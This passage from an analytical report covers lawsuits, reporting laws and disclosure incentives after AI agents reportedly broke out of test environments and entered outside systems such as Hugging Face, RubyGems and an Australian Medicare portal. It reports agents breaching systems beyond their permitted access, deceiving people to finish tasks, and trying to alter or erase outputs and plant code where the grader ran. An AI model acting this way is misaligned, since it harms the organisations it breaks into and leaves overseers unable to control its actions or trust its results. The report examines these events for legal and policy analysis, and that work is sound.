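State law lets California's Attorney General enforce the Unfair Competition Law and sue over a public nuisance without showing that the state lost anything. Attorney General Rob Bonta filed his case on 16 November in the same court as LASST. According to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*, it was the first case a state had brought specifically over the alleged cyberattacks.

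Bonta argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew that its models could find new flaws and attack networks on their own, and that they sometimes deceived people to finish a task. As further support, Bonta says that OpenAI stripped the experimental versions of protections that it keeps on the versions it sells. It then relied on a test environment that it had reason to think was weak, and "ignored or missed" signs that agents were already outside it.

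If OpenAI missed the signs, it was at most negligent, but if it ignored them, it may have acted knowingly, which would support a claim under the computer-access law. OpenAI's account includes examples of both.

California Attorney General Bonta also overstates one point when he alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's published timeline, an internal alert on 19 July led its investigators to the stolen credentials. The delay looks bad in either version, but a lab that found the problem itself, even if late, has a somewhat better defence.

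The claim about OpenAI's public statements seems stronger than the one about its agents. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, and the state doesn't have to prove the company meant to. Bonta alleges OpenAI promised robust monitoring and secure test environments while breaking its own internal policies. A court could compare those promises with records of which tests had monitors. OpenAI may reply that its statements described its products rather than its research, or were too general to mislead anyone.

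The other claim is public nuisance, which in California means an unreasonable interference with something a community, or a considerable number of people, is entitled to enjoy. Blocking a public road is a traditional example. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the state's theory that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the social value of such testing.

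A nuisance claim suits California's purpose because a court can order the defendant to remove a continuing danger before anyone is hurt. To show that the danger continues, Bonta cites other incidents, including access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June and more than 80 cases in which OpenAI admitted it had lost control of agents during testing. International Business Times UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

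Courts have disagreed about how broadly nuisance law applies. In California, paint manufacturers that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million after losing a nuisance case. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson because it thought nuisance law should not be used to regulate products. OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed only a few organisations and merely worried everyone else, whereas lead paint was already in people's houses.

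The company hasn't yet had to answer these allegations in court. Its spokesman listed what it had done since July. At a New York Times conference, Sam Altman rejected the state's description of events but called the breach a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He also defended gradual release to the public as the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks appear only in real use. This is a weak response to the complaint, which is about tests that involved no customers.

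A lab that warns the public about a danger makes it easier to prove later that the danger was foreseeable. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had called the breach a "warning shot", and Bonta argues that the company had been warning of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. California's rules of evidence bar a plaintiff from using improvements made after an accident to prove earlier negligence, but they don't give public warnings the same protection.

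### Florida, the FTC and the other inquiries

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June, before the breach, mainly over harm it alleges ChatGPT does to users. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* lists ten claims and reports that the state wants damages, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. On 28 September James Uthmeier, Florida's Attorney General, asked a court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction, which would apply while the case goes on.

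Uthmeier wants to stop OpenAI from developing new models until a third party has approved its safeguards, including protection against automated cyberattacks. He also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and to stop OpenAI from giving it human-like attributes or advertising it as "safe, accurate, or reliable", according to The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk'* (2026). The Blaze is a conservative outlet, and the article favours the motion. La Nación's *La nueva batalla judicial de Florida con la IA* reports that the motion cites the access to Hugging Face and an incident involving an Australian government health system.

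Courts normally grant a temporary injunction only if the plaintiff is likely to win and waiting would do harm that money can't repair. The break-ins may help Uthmeier argue that OpenAI can't govern itself, but they have little to do with the injuries in his June complaint. A judge may also hesitate to halt a company's research in California because of what its chatbot told people in Florida. In late October, Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* described the request without mentioning a ruling. Florida also has a criminal investigation, but La Nación links it to a 2025 university shooting whose perpetrator had used ChatGPT, rather than to the break-ins.

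The FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. An unnamed source cited in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and plans to question the companies' top executives.

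The interest in marketing suggests that the FTC, like California, may find it easier to prove that a company made a misleading promise than that it is responsible for an agent's actions. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can obtain an order, often for 20 years, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 over violations of a 2012 order. An FTC case over the July incident would therefore cost OpenAI little at first but could make a later incident very expensive. It is hard to say how far the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, will go, because he sits on a White House AI task force that, in Engadget's view, is more interested in American leadership than in regulation.

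Bonta may also act against other companies. In September he said his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Eight states sued OpenAI in October over ChatGPT's effect on its users.

| Proceeding | Main legal ground | What the plaintiff or agency wants | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|
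| LASST against OpenAI | Unfair competition, partly through the computer-access law | Injunction, no damages | Filed on 29 September; OpenAI denies the claims |
| California against OpenAI | Unfair competition and public nuisance | Injunction, penalties, restitution and profits | Filed on 16 November; no ruling |
| Florida against OpenAI and Altman | Deceptive practices and other claims, mostly about ChatGPT | Halt to new models without outside approval, among other terms | Injunction requested on 28 September; no ruling reported in late October |
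| FTC inquiry | Possible consumer protection violations | Documents and reportedly testimony | Subpoenas confirmed in mid-October |

### Whether plaintiffs should have to prove fault

Under strict liability, victims in these cases would not have to prove that the lab was negligent. This is a practical argument for strict liability, in addition to Weil's, because the evidence needed to prove negligence is in the lab's own records. A victim has to know which alerts the lab received, who read them and what it would have cost to stop.

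The July breach makes it look easier than it is to prove what went wrong inside a lab, because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outsiders read transcripts. Bonta's experience may be more typical. He alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), he accuses the company of repeatedly obstructing his investigations. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. If an attorney general with subpoena powers has this much trouble getting evidence, a small company that notices strange traffic on its servers will struggle too.

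Requiring plaintiffs to prove fault also has the advantage of producing information. In a negligence case the plaintiff can demand internal messages and question employees under oath, and the court has to decide whether a particular precaution was worth taking. Other labs then learn what courts expect of them. Under strict liability the parties might argue only about whose model it was and how much damage it did, so a lab could pay damages without the public learning that its staff had dismissed an alert.

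A finding of negligence may also hurt a lab's reputation more than a strict-liability judgment, which shows only that an accident happened. Customers who learn that a lab was careless have a reason to prefer its rivals. That would help them distinguish one lab's incidents from another's. But OpenAI's revenue rose by half in the quarter when it admitted the breach, and much of the embarrassing detail was public by August. Most lawsuits also settle, often on confidential terms, so much of what the lawyers find may never become public. The effect on reputation is therefore a weak reason to make every victim prove fault.

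Ramakrishnan's warning that lawsuits discourage labs from investigating poorly understood risks applies more strongly to negligence than to strict liability. A lab that studies how its agents escape creates documents showing that it knew they could. Under strict liability, it would owe compensation whether or not it knew, so studying escapes could mostly help it by preventing the next accident. It might still worry about punitive damages, which depend on how blameworthy it was.

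Courts could also shift the burden of proof without adopting strict liability. Under the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur, a jury may infer negligence from the accident itself if such accidents rarely happen without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused the harm. The usual example is a barrel falling out of a warehouse window. A lab controls its own test environment, so it meets the second condition. It is much less clear that agents rarely escape from careful labs, because nobody has run such tests carefully for long enough to know.

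Negligence seems adequate in principle for a breach like July's, because a cheap precaution was available. Strict liability would matter more if a model escaped even though the lab had taken every known precaution, leaving somebody else to pay for the damage.

### A new corporate crime

A criminal conviction would carry more stigma than a civil judgment, but current law makes a conviction unlikely. To convict a company, an American prosecutor generally has to show that an employee committed the crime in the course of his work. In 1987, one federal appeals court allowed a jury to decide what a bank knew by combining what its different employees knew. But what OpenAI's teams noticed in May and June, even combined, does not amount to an intention to break into Hugging Face.

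A legislature could fill the gap by making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent its AI from breaking into other people's computers. British bribery law has worked similarly since 2011. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to win it business, the company is guilty even if its directors knew nothing, unless it can prove it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. Under an equivalent law for AI, the prosecutor would show that a lab's agent broke in, and the lab would have to prove that its monitoring, its sandbox and its rules for stopping a test had been adequate.

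This offence would solve the problem of intent and leave the burden of proof with the lab, the only party that has the records. The usual objection is that a conviction should mean somebody did something wicked, and an unlucky lab might only have misjudged its sandbox. The defence of adequate procedures is meant to protect such a lab, but it brings back the problem of defining "adequate". Companies could respond by writing policies that nobody follows. A lab that feared prosecution would also have even more reason to keep quiet about a break-in that nobody else had noticed.

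### What a court could order

A court is more likely to order specific precautions than to issue a general order not to hack anyone, because judges dislike injunctions that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. It could require OpenAI to run monitors on every hacking test, give named staff the authority to stop a test, keep logs and let an outside expert inspect them. The two sides could also agree to such terms in a settlement.

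A court order requiring precautions binds a lab whether or not the lab thinks they are worthwhile, because disobeying the order is contempt of court. But a judge would have to choose precautions for systems that change every few months. OpenAI will also argue that it has already adopted many of them, which weakens the case for an order.

A long halt to development, which Florida wants, would hurt OpenAI far more than a fine because its rivals would keep going, but it is also much less likely. California in particular has reason to be careful. The Los Angeles Times cites an August finding that the AI industry brought the state $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. The federal government may object as well. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed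 his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order doesn't override state law by itself, but an act of Congress could.

California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, so the total depends almost entirely on what a court counts as a violation. For comparison, OpenAI's annualised revenue of about $50 billion works out to roughly $137 million a day.

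| What the court counts | Penalty for both defendants | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| 80 losses of control | $400,000 | About 4 minutes |
| 700 agents that joined the July attack | $3.5 million | About 37 minutes |
| 1 million misled customers (an invented number) | $5 billion | About 5 weeks |

The penalty would be trivial if a court counted each incident or agent as a violation, but it could be large if the court counted each misleading statement or each person reached. In 2022 a California appeals court left Johnson & Johnson with $302 million in penalties for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. OpenAI takes in $302 million in revenue in a little over two days.

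Restitution and the surrender of profits could add to these sums, but the state would have to show which money came from the misconduct. Experiments on a model that OpenAI never sold earned nothing directly, so Bonta would have to argue that customers paid for ChatGPT because they believed the company's promises about safe testing. That would be hard to show, because most customers have probably never read any of those promises.

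In the invented monitoring example, a $302 million penalty would not be enough to make the lab buy the system. The lab would have to face a cost of about $933 million. For penalties alone to reach that figure at California's full rate, a court would have to find about 187,000 violations by each defendant.

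## Reporting duties, fines and incidents that stayed hidden

Even a large penalty deters a lab only if somebody finds out what its models did. Hugging Face detected the July break-in on its own and announced it within days. Outsiders learned of other incidents months after they happened, and California says that OpenAI has lost control of its agents more often than it has told the public.

### How long outsiders waited

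In May, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public package registry for the programming language Ruby, with hundreds of packages. Some of these tried to steal users' login credentials, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April.

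| Incident | When it began | When the lab's role came out | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, three organisations | April | 30 July | 91 to 120 |
| OpenAI's agents, RubyGems | May | After 21 July | More than 50 |
| OpenAI's agent, Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September | 84 |
| OpenAI's agents, Hugging Face | 11 July | 21 July | 10 |

Meta, like Anthropic, has said it found its AI systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Google's models reportedly got into three companies in May. The dates of the Meta and Google cases are too uncertain to calculate the delay between incident and disclosure.

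Each delay combines the time a lab took to notice an incident with the time it took to tell anyone. In the Hugging Face case, eight of the ten days passed before OpenAI's alert on 19 July, so better monitoring would have helped much more than a stricter duty to report. In the Medicare case, where the delay was 84 days, OpenAI may have noticed the entry in June and kept quiet, or it may have found the entry in September while searching old logs. A reporting deadline would have helped only if OpenAI had noticed the entry early.

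OpenAI's silence is easier to establish in what it calls the wiki incident. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. (These posts are unrelated to the 17,000 events in the log of the Hugging Face attack.) The researchers rebuilt deleted pages from the site's edit history and published their report on 4 September. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised a policy on reporting such behaviour, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

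The wiki incident fits a wider pattern. Reuters reports that AI companies often disclosed breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had discovered them. The researchers found traces that agents had left on a public website. An agent that reads files on a company's private server may leave nothing for outsiders to find, which would weaken deterrence.

### More than 80 losses of control

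According to NPR, California says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its models more than 80 times, which is more than the company has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found.

Some of the 80 incidents may not have been attacks. The California Attorney General's complaint refers to losses of control, but his office also described the Hugging Face attack as "one of at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, so nobody outside the company can say how many harmed other people.

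According to unconfirmed press reports, only 27 of these cases were public, roughly a third of the incidents OpenAI had counted. If that figure is right, the exposure probability in the formula for a lab's choice would be below the 50 per cent in the invented example, and lower still if OpenAI missed some incidents. But small incidents are probably the most likely to stay hidden, so a break-in as large as July's may be much more likely to become public.

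Other states have also struggled to get information. In August a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that the company "released" an experimental model in July. However, the research model behind most of the attack was never released. OpenAI's spokesman says the company has made an extensive and transparent effort to understand its models' misbehaviour, citing its technical report, the independent investigation it commissioned and its notices to affected organisations.

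On 16 September OpenAI published the disclosure policy it had promised. In it, according to Reuters, the company said it would err on the side of transparency "even when significance is uncertain". This promises more than any of the laws below would require. But two months later, according to California, OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer losses of control than it had admitted to the state. The policy may work better for new incidents than for old ones. It is also voluntary, and LawAI warns that competitive considerations could change how open a lab chooses to be.

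### California's definition of a critical safety incident

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Any of the following counts as a critical safety incident:

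- Someone accesses, changes or copies out a model's weights without permission, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines catastrophic risk by a threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
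- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

None of the 2026 incidents is known to have killed or injured anyone or caused damage near $1 billion, so deception is the remaining possible ground for reporting. Some of the agents in the July breach tried to alter or erase their outputs and to plant code where the grader ran. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exception for evaluations probably wouldn't apply. OpenAI could still argue that the agents' deception didn't demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It makes that judgement itself before deciding whether to report, and an honest lab could get it wrong.

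The computing threshold creates another gap. LawAI says public data don't show whether the research model behind most of the July attack took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. If it took fewer, whether OpenAI owed a report would depend on what the GPT-5.6 Sol agents did. More efficient training will also let labs build equally dangerous models below the threshold.

LawAI points out that the state learns little when a lab does report an incident. The lab must state when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in use inside the company, along with a "short and plain" description. The law does not authorise the Office of Emergency Services to demand a technical investigation or a follow-up. The office may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other labs that may have the same weakness.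 The public gets only an annual summary.

### Europe's wider but less certain duty

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The drafters wrote this definition for AI systems with a specific use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models.

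Read literally, the definition probably leaves out the Hugging Face breach, because the company does not count as critical infrastructure and "property" appears to mean physical objects. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model, with "(self-)exfiltration" of its weights and cyberattacks as examples. LawAI argues that "self" shows that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. That is weak evidence, since a model that copies out its own weights is still taking something from its developer. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice is better evidence, because labs that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach that their model's involvement led to, within five days of becoming aware of the breach.

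OpenAI signed the code and reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office. It did not report the RubyGems incident, and has not said whether it reported the one in Australia. One possible reason is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and lawyers disagree about how far it covers models that a lab uses only internally. Sol was released publicly on 9 July, two days before the Hugging Face break-in, so the involvement of its agents connected the whole incident to a model on the market. A lab would have a better excuse for not reporting a break-in that involved only unreleased models.

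The table applies the two laws to the known cases. The European column uses the Commission's broad reading and assumes that a marketed model was involved.

| Incident | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Possibly, because of the deception | Yes |
| RubyGems | Probably not | Probably, because of the attempts to steal credentials |
| Medicare portal | Probably not | Probably, depending on how serious the access was |
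| Break-ins by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models | Probably not | Probably, for the serious ones |
| Wiki posts | Only if agents used the site to deceive OpenAI's monitoring | Doubtful, since anyone could post there |

New York's RAISE Act will give labs 72 hours to report an incident, but it takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it covers none of these cases. Its definition of an incident largely follows California's, so labs probably wouldn't have to report most of these cases even if they happened again. Illinois has passed an audit law, and some members of Congress propose requiring independent security audits of the developers of the most powerful models. Unlike a duty to report, an audit can uncover an incident that the lab missed or decided not to mention. An audit would have caught the RubyGems or Medicare cases only if the auditor had examined logs from research and testing as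 well as product safeguards.

Legal definitions of an incident may also affect a lab's internal investigations. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that its risk assessments may draw on investigations of "serious incidents or critical safety incidents", the terms used in European and Californian law. The assessments also draw on other evidence, but a lab that investigates thoroughly only when an incident meets one of these definitions could learn little from a near miss.

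### What a lab risks by keeping quiet

The maximum fines differ even more than the definitions:

| Law | Deadline | Maximum fine | Time OpenAI needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days from discovery | $1 million per violation | About 10 minutes |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | About 10 to 32 minutes |
| EU AI Act | Without undue delay, or five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the code | 3 per cent of the previous year's worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher | About 3 days |

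The last figure assumes that OpenAI's 2025 revenue was about $13.5 billion, four times its apparent revenue in the third quarter of that year. Three per cent of $13.5 billion is roughly $400 million. The fine a lab could face rises with its revenue from the previous year.

To see whether such fines would make a lab report, suppose again that exposure costs it $300 million and that outsiders have a 50 per cent chance of uncovering an incident it hides. Reporting costs the lab $300 million for certain. Silence costs it an expected $150 million, plus half of any fine for failing to report. The lab therefore reports only if the fine is above $300 million. In general it reports if

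F > L × (1 − q) ÷ q

where F is the fine, L is the cost of exposure and q is the chance that someone else uncovers the incident. California's $1 million raises the expected cost of silence to $150.5 million, which changes nothing. A European fine of $400 million raises it to $350 million, so the lab reports. But if outsiders would uncover only one hidden incident in ten, the fine would have to exceed $2.7 billion.

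A large fine for concealing an incident has an advantage over lower damages for labs that report one. The fine discourages concealment without reducing what a lab pays for the incident, so the lab keeps its reason to prevent it.

A fine for failing to report an incident can punish only a lab that knew about it. SB 53's reporting deadline starts when the lab discovers the incident, so a lab with poor monitoring has less to report than one with good monitoring. LawAI proposes adding a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents. Without that duty, a higher fine could give a lab a reason not to look for incidents.

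### What companies tell their investors

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, must tell investors about material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In theory, an AI developer that expects to pay for the harm it causes will have to disclose the danger, because the payment would matter to its shareholders.

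*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases with 18,229 filings by 328 companies that had provided or used the AI systems involved. Two language models sorted the incidents and the filings' warnings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. The researchers then looked at whether a company had warned of an incident's type of risk before it happened, and whether it did so in its next filing. They could make both comparisons for 1,901 incidents.

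In 950 cases, almost exactly half, the company did not mention the type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 it did so both times, and in 99 only afterwards. In the other seven, the company dropped its warning after the incident, for unrelated reasons. Filings covered 67 per cent of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but only 2 per cent of harms to society at large, such as damage to the supply of reliable information. For example, Alphabet's filings covered the kind of failure in which its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but not the harm to independent Turkish news outlets that lost 60 to 80 per cent of their traffic after Google changed its search algorithms.

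Companies mention some risks more often than others, but that does not fully explain the gap. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, they found that 29 per cent of social harms would have had an earlier warning by chance. The actual share was 1 per cent. This fits the theory that companies disclose a danger when it threatens their own finances, although the researchers observed only what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost them.

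Even half overstates what investors learn, because a general sentence about a type of risk counted as a match. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents. When they had already warned of the risk, they usually left the wording unchanged or revised it without adding anything about the danger. Meta added AI agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already materialised.

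Disclosure has improved in one respect, as the share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68 per cent in 2022 to 26 per cent in the first half of 2026. But standard warnings can become common without helping readers identify which companies are dangerous. Earlier research on cybersecurity found that companies' warnings predicted later breaches until SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure. A general warning may even protect a company. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a study that found share prices react less to AI incidents when the company had already disclosed the risk. More specific disclosure can work better, since injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

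The study provides little evidence about hidden incidents because its databases rely heavily on press coverage. It also leaves out OpenAI, which is privately owned but linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet. Anthropic now has to file reports as a listed company, but a break-in that cost it $50 million would amount to about 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Few investors would consider that loss important, though the organisation whose computers the agents had entered might consider the break-in important.

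### Learning from incidents without excusing them

Laws that punish a lab for the incidents it reports give it a reason to report less, but promising not to punish it removes part of its reason to prevent the next incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) examines how nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare, handle this tradeoff. It finds that reporting systems are rarely designed both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies accountable. Industries that want both may need separate systems.

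American aviation separates accident investigation from punishment. Airlines and pilots must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents, and the board investigates the causes. It can't regulate or fine anyone, and plaintiffs can't use its accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Companies have a reason to cooperate because those that take part in an investigation get access to what the investigators learn. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a separate agency, can still punish those who broke the rules.

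Pilots and other staff can report lesser events to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which does not regulate airlines, runs the system for the FAA and keeps the names of people who file reports confidential. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty for it. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and an injured passenger can still sue.

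A similar system for AI would conflict with Weil's proposal to award punitive damages after near misses, the events that aviation regulators most want people to report. The conflict would be smaller if the system protected labs only from fines, and only for incidents they reported themselves. Victims could still sue, and the state could still punish labs for incidents they had hidden. But a lab would have to trust that its report would not become the plaintiffs' best evidence, and Bonta has used OpenAI's past warnings against the company, which will not encourage that trust.

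A lab would also be harder to keep anonymous than a pilot. There are thousands of pilots, but only a handful of labs could have filed a report about hundreds of agents attacking a software company. The agency could still withhold the lab's name from the public and describe the weakness to its competitors. If other labs had heard in May that agents could turn a package service into a message board, they could have checked their own systems.

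How well reporting works also depends on which agency receives the reports. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes prefer not to seek reports that could make them look bad, and that companies may trust an agency more if it can't punish them. But such an agency can't force a reluctant lab to cooperate. Aviation regulators can learn a good deal even if many pilots never file a report, but there are so few AI labs that a reporting system for them depends on every one taking part.

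In the EU, reporting an incident already doesn't count as admitting wrongdoing. LawAI suggests also protecting anyone who reports an incident from sanctions, or at least having the AI Office treat labs that report all their incidents as acting in good faith. In Executive Order N-9-26, California's governor asks state agencies to recommend a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover breaches like July's. LawAI proposes that a cyberattack by a model, or a model's escape from its developer's controls, should be reportable as soon as it happens, whether or not anyone is harmed. Labs would also report near misses they consider important, and the state could compel records and testimony.

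This would cover most of the 2026 cases, and an event such as a break-in is much easier to identify than an increase in catastrophic risk. It would also produce many more reports, with dozens from OpenAI alone, and officials could miss a serious incident among minor escapes. Governments could ask for a short notice of every incident and a full investigation of only a few, but most still don't have enough expertise to choose the right few.

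Employees can reveal incidents that a lab decides to hide. NPR reports that California accuses OpenAI of discouraging its staff from speaking up about safety. SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the authorities, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They must also have reasonable cause to believe that the lab is breaking the Act or that a catastrophic risk creates a specific and substantial danger. An engineer who maintained the package service and found agents leaving messages there might meet neither condition. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting something illegal, but it is still unclear whether a lab breaks the law when its agents hack a stranger by accident.

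## Whether labs gain from describing incidents as proof of danger

Many commentators think that a lab whose model breaks into another company has proof that the model is powerful, and wants investors and governments to know. Those who expect fines, lawsuits and reporting duties to deter labs assume the opposite, that a lab would rather nobody heard about its failures. In the formula for the lab's choice, G is the gain from publicity. The larger G is, the less the lab loses from an incident and the less reason it has to prevent one.

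Critics make the argument in three strengths:

- Labs stage incidents.
- Labs exaggerate incidents that really happened.
- Labs don't want incidents, but profit from how they describe them afterwards.

These versions require very different gains. In the invented monitoring example, a break-in cost the lab $200 million in repairs and delay, and exposure cost it another $300 million. A lab that staged a break-in would announce it, so it would certainly pay both sums, and the publicity would have to be worth more than $500 million. A lab that exaggerates has already suffered the break-in, so it only needs the alarming description to bring in more than it adds to the lab's legal bills. The third version requires only some gain, however small.

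### Who holds which version

The belief that OpenAI staged the breach seems to have been common online, but it has few named defenders. Soon after OpenAI's announcement, Alderson wrote in *The first known runaway AI agent* that most people seemed to think it was a marketing stunt, a view he rejects. Hussain (2026) comes closest to defending the belief in print, saying in *Who's afraid of 'rogue AI'?* that the chronology suggests someone "carefully sequenced" the episodes as part of a publicity campaign. Hugging Face, OpenAI and Anthropic all made their announcements in the second half of July.

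This claim is about the timing of announcements, not about who caused the break-ins. Hussain also relays the view that OpenAI had simply failed to secure its test environment. Even the claim about timing is weak, because Hugging Face spoke first and Anthropic may have searched its own records in response to OpenAI's news.

Several critics think the labs exaggerate. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, says in AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test* that basic engineering practice would have prevented the breach. She thinks OpenAI benefits from crediting its models with autonomy or intent they lack. In The Indian Express' *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, an assistant professor at IIT Bombay accepts that the incident happened but objects to words such as "agent" and "message board", which make software sound human and therefore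 more capable. According to Hussain, the New York Post cited industry insiders who claim that OpenAI and Anthropic oversold their incidents.

In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, technology industry critic Marx distrusts the industry's warnings of human extinction and attributes them to a financial motive. This criticism is about forecasts, so it doesn't show whether anyone staged a break-in.

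Serazio (2026) makes the mildest version of the argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, thinks the risks can be real and that warnings about them still help to sell the product, "intentional or not". Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was a PR announcement first and an admission second. But he also calls OpenAI's testing completely reckless, which makes sense only if the danger is real. A columnist in Mint accuses AI leaders of sophisticated manipulation but accepts that their agents may soon be able to do unprecedented harm.

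### Whether danger impresses investors

Serazio suggests that describing AI as dangerous can help sell it, joking that if AI can wipe out civilisation, it can surely handle your work emails. Investors in AI pay mostly for what the technology might do later, so evidence that it is powerful may raise their hopes even when that evidence is alarming. The Mint columnist adds that people notice bad news more than good, so a story about agents attacking a company spreads further than one about drug discovery.

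The usual historical evidence is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company held back the full version because it feared people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released the model in stages until November. Parmy Olson writes in an April 2026 Straits Times column, *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*, that nothing came of the release except greater curiosity about OpenAI. In Hindustan Times' *‘Primarily a PR story’*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, describes OpenAI's July statement as part of the same campaign. He thinks the company warns of danger to suggest that its technology deserves large investments and privileged regulatory status.

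GPT-2 shows that a lab can attract attention by being cautious. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, between the first announcement in February and the full release. But nobody has shown that the warning helped bring in the money. A harmless release also doesn't prove that the warning was insincere, since OpenAI could not know when it announced the model what people would do with it.

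The comparison with July 2026 is also loose. In 2019 OpenAI looked prudent for holding back a model that it warned strangers might misuse, whereas in 2026 it had to admit that its own tests had harmed another company. A company may attract customers by warning that its product is too powerful for general release, but it probably won't attract them by admitting that it has already hurt someone.

Olson also cites studies, going back to the 1940s, in which speakers were more persuasive to educated or sceptical listeners when they acknowledged weaknesses in their case. In the best-known early experiments, Carl Hovland and his colleagues gave American soldiers talks that either mentioned opposing arguments or left them out. The finding may explain why a chief executive tells senators that AI could go wrong. But it is a poor guide to how people react when AI does go wrong, because none of the speakers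 had to admit harming anyone.

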